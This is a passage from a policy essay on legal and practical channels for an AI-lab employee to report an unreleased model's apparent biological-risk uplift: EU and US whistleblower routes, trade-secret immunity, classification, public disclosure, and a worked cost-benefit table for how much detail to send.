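At the end of November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act to its AI Office. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the intended users. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

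The inbox would suit a layered report, because Ruth could send the allegation first and the summary only if the reply came from someone who understood it. A telephone hotline also allows follow-up questions but is harder to use anonymously over several weeks.

The European Commission's tool uses certified encryption, according to CADE's *EU Commission launches confidential whistle-blower tool for reporting AI Act violations*. Encryption keeps strangers from reading a transcript, but it doesn't protect the contents once an official opens the file and forwards it to a colleague. Someone at the AI Office would still have to recognise which pages were dangerous.

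The tool is also meant for reporting breaches of the AI Act, not dangers in general. The Act does require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that hid a biological result might have broken it. But Ruth's model has never been on the European market, so the Act may not apply to it.

People who use the tool have been legally protected from retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). This protection comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws. An employee in Paris could probably rely on it, but Ruth works in San Francisco. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities as recipients of reports, so her company might be able to fire her for using the tool.

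### AIWI's question service

AIWI's *Third Opinion* is a service for insiders who want to know whether a result is alarming before they report it to anyone. The user writes a question containing nothing confidential and submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. AIWI's staff arrange an anonymous call to refine the question, then look for independent experts, whom the user can suggest or reject. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, experts must agree to keep the exchange confidential before they see the question. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

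AIWI gives the example of Tom, who notices that his company does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. After the call, he instead asks what factors should decide whether a lab publishes its evaluations, and for examples of what leading labs have done. The experts can answer this without learning where Tom works.

Ruth could ask something similar: "If a model doubles the share of novices who complete a laboratory-style task, in a trial of 100 people, how worried should its developer be, and what else would you want to know?" The question is close to her summary, contains no hazardous detail, and could get a useful answer, such as that the task matters more than the percentage.

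The service works less well if the answer depends on the biology. AIWI asks users to be as specific as they can without identifying themselves, since a general question may get a general answer. That is good advice for most subjects, but a specific question about a pathogen could itself be hazardous. AIWI suggests that users check whether a knowledgeable colleague could work out who wrote the question. A user with a biological concern would also need to check whether the question would help an attacker.

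AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right, and answers can take several weeks. Experts may also let a question inform their own research if they don't disclose where it came from. That rule is reasonable for most topics but poor for a question about how a model helped with a weapon.

### A lawyer and the trade-secret immunity

Users who are still worried after the experts reply can ask AIWI to refer them to a support organisation with lawyers. Conversations between these lawyers and their clients are legally privileged. A lawyer could help Ruth decide who should get which layer, and could approach an official on her behalf without naming her. Most support organisations have no AI specialists of their own, as AIWI's *Contact Hub* acknowledges, though they can bring in AIWI's experts. Few lawyers could tell which part of a transcript is dangerous, and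 a law firm's email is not a secure place to store one. Ruth can get most of the advice she needs by describing the documents without handing them over.

If she does need to share company secrets, federal law offers some protection. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 (official text on govinfo), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, it extends to contractors and consultants but does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the material.

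A court first applied the immunity in 2018, in a case described in Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination. The employer countersued, alleging that she had kept trade secrets and passed some to her lawyer. The court found that the immunity covered this disclosure, which she had made under a court order.

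The main limit for Ruth is that the immunity covers only reports of a "suspected violation of law." Her report of a misleading public statement should qualify, because the statement would break SB 53, but a report of a danger that breaks no law might not. The immunity also covers only trade-secret claims, so the company could still try to sue her for breach of contract. However, SB 53 would prevent the company from enforcing a contract against her for a protected report to the Attorney General.

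The conditions in Section 1833(b) would help to contain hazardous material, although the law was not written with biology in mind. A person keeps the immunity only by sharing the secret in confidence or filing it under seal. Ruth's lawyer would therefore have a reason to ask for sealing even if neither the lawyer nor the judge understood the biological hazard. Congress could set a similar condition in a whistleblower law, protecting the disclosure of hazardous biological detail only if the employee gave it in confidence to a recipient qualified to handle it. The condition would be fair only if such recipients existed and employees knew how to reach them.

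### If the government classifies the results

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which orders federal agencies to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under conditions that include nondisclosure. Agencies may share their assessments with developers.

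The order does not mention biology, so Ruth's results fall outside it, though a later order could go further. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that after the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing for several dangers, including biological weapons. He did not propose keeping the results secret, but biological results are an obvious candidate for secrecy.

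Suppose the government tested Ruth's model for biological risk, classified the result and shared it with a few people at the company, including her. Her own earlier trial would probably remain unclassified, since the company ran it. She could still report that trial in layers, but she would have to leave out the government's result. Even saying that a federal test had reached the same conclusion might disclose classified information.

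The federal bill would then protect Ruth much less, because it covers only a "lawful act" of reporting and, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, has no separate provision for classified information. If she emailed a classified result to a senator's office, she would probably be breaking the law, and her employer could argue that the bill did not protect her. Sending it to the California Attorney General would be no safer, because SB 53 does not authorise anyone to share federal classified information with the state.

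She might have a lawful alternative. Section 416 allows an individual to disclose classified information to the inspector general of an intelligence agency, following the security rules. Even if she had no authority to see the information, the law would treat the disclosure as authorised and override any nondisclosure agreement. The NSA is an intelligence agency with an inspector general, so an employee could take a complaint about an NSA test to that office. It is less certain that she could then use the route to Congress, because she would have to show that her employer was a contractor to the intelligence community and that testing an AI model was an intelligence activity.

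Classification would also give the transcripts secure storage, government-vetted readers, and criminal penalties for passing documents on, none of which SB 53 provides. But fewer people could find mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. A centre with expert biologists would also be a good place to send Ruth's transcripts.

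Secrecy can cover much more than dangerous details. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published the framework it uses to evaluate models. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. The columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* accepts that secret approval methods do not inspire confidence, but thinks there is not yet much of a method to hide. He also thinks that what the government learns about offensive cyber capabilities is worth keeping private.

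The government could keep its biology test questions secret and still publish the standard and the names of the models it had tested. If it classified all of this, an employee might be unable even to allege that her company had misrepresented a test, because the test's existence would be secret.

### Whether to protect people who go public

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who takes a warning to the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect her if she has already reported inside or outside the company and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The proposal excludes classified information.

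They concede that American law has not protected direct public disclosure in this way, but note that other jurisdictions do when the danger is imminent. They mainly argue that the present rules make an employee choose between staying with official channels that have failed and going public and losing all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, since a company could develop its models freely if its staff could warn the public once a danger appeared.

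In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) defend the bill's narrower approach, arguing that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. They consider it sensible that the bill protects reports of danger only if made to officials or within the company, although they acknowledge that this excludes the media and watchdog groups "for better or worse".

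Biological risk is a stronger objection to protecting publication than trade secrecy is. The exclusion for classified information would not cover Ruth's transcripts, because they belong to a private company. A more dangerous model would make it easier for her to show an imminent and serious danger, but it would also make her transcripts more harmful if published. On that ground, AIWI's proposal would protect publication most readily when it was most hazardous. Gitau and colleagues intend their conditions to discourage irresponsible disclosures, but the conditions depend on how the official channels performed and how serious the danger is, not on what the employee publishes.

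Congress could instead protect the warning but not the technical detail. An employee who met one of AIWI's conditions could publish the allegation and a summary like Ruth's, but would have no protection for publishing transcripts, the type of agent, the stage of work, or a way around a safeguard that still worked. The public would learn that the company had misled it, and officials would face pressure to ask for the rest.

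It is hard to decide which details are hazardous. An employer would have an incentive to claim that some number in a published summary was hazardous, and an employee who feared losing her protection over one careless sentence might publish nothing. Two provisions would help. The employee could keep her protection if she reasonably believed that she had left out hazardous detail, and the employer would have to prove otherwise. She could also send her text to an official reviewer beforehand, who would have a short deadline, perhaps ten days, to mark dangerous passages. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the employee could publish. The Gabbard complaint is a good reason to write that last rule into the law.

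Even without the evidence itself, a published allegation that names an archive and a date is harder to dismiss than a general expression of concern, because a journalist can ask the company whether the archive exists. This matters to an employee whose managers and regulators have both ignored her, and who may see a warning alone as a poor substitute for evidence.

### How much detail is worth sending

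We can express the choice between the layers as a calculation. A report does more good than harm if the chance that it prompts action, multiplied by the harm that action would avert, exceeds the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm the leak would add. All the numbers below are invented. Harm is in arbitrary units, and a successful response to Ruth's report averts 100 of them.

Suppose a leaked allegation adds 1 unit of harm, mostly by attracting attention, while a leaked summary adds 10 and leaked transcripts add 200. The transcripts get the highest figure because the model is unreleased, so a leak would let anyone read answers that only the company's staff can otherwise get.

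| What Ruth sends | Expected harm averted | Expected harm from leaks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation | 10% × 100 = 10 | 30% × 1 = 0.3 | 9.7 |
| Allegation and summary | 25% × 100 = 25 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 23 |
| Both, with experts reading the transcripts at the company | 30% × 100 = 30 | 2 + (1% × 200) = 4 | 26 |
| Both, with the transcripts sent to several offices | 30% × 100 = 30 | 2 + (10% × 200) = 22 | 8 |

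Ruth should compare each extra layer with the report she could send without it, not only with silence. All four reports are better than silence, which scores zero, so comparing them only with silence could lead her to send the transcripts to several offices, even though sending the allegation alone is better. The transcripts raise the chance of action by 5 percentage points, which averts 5 more units of harm. They are worth including only if the chance that they leak is below 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%.

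The break-even chance of a leak is higher if the case depends on the transcripts. Suppose the company insists that the model's answers were wrong, so the summary has only a 10% chance of prompting action, while an expert's reading of the transcripts would raise it to 40%. Sending the transcripts would then avert 30 more units, and the break-even chance of a leak would be 15%. Ruth would do well to send the summary first and offer the transcripts only if the company disputes it.

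How much detail a report should include depends more on the ratio between the harm that action would avert and the harm a leak would add than on how dangerous the model is. If both harms doubled, the break-even leak risk would stay the same. The ratio changes a great deal when a model goes on sale. Action might then avert 400 units of harm, because many more people can use the model, while leaked transcripts might add only 50, because an attacker could put similar questions to the model directly. The same 5-point rise in the chance of action would then justify a leak risk of up to 40%.

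Nobody has good values for these inputs. Among the cases AIWI has collected, one insider's reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles, and another's testimony shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. But neither case concerned biology, and prominent examples like these don't show how often reporting succeeds. There are no figures for leaks of biological reports. The calculation is more useful for comparing two versions of a report than for deciding whether to report.

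It also gives some support to the compromise on going public. Suppose officials have ignored Ruth, and publishing her allegation would have a 15% chance of prompting action. Publication makes the allegation certain to spread, so it does 1 unit of harm and averts an expected 15. Publishing the transcripts would do 200 units of harm. Action averts only 100, so publishing them would do more harm than good even if it guaranteed a response.

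The result is less clear for a model already on sale. With the figures of 400 and 50, publishing the transcripts as well as the summary would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of action by more than 12.5 percentage points. A rule that never protected the release of technical detail would therefore sometimes deter a disclosure that would have done more good than harm. The alternative is to let each employee make this estimate alone, after a dispute with her employer and about material she may not be able to assess.
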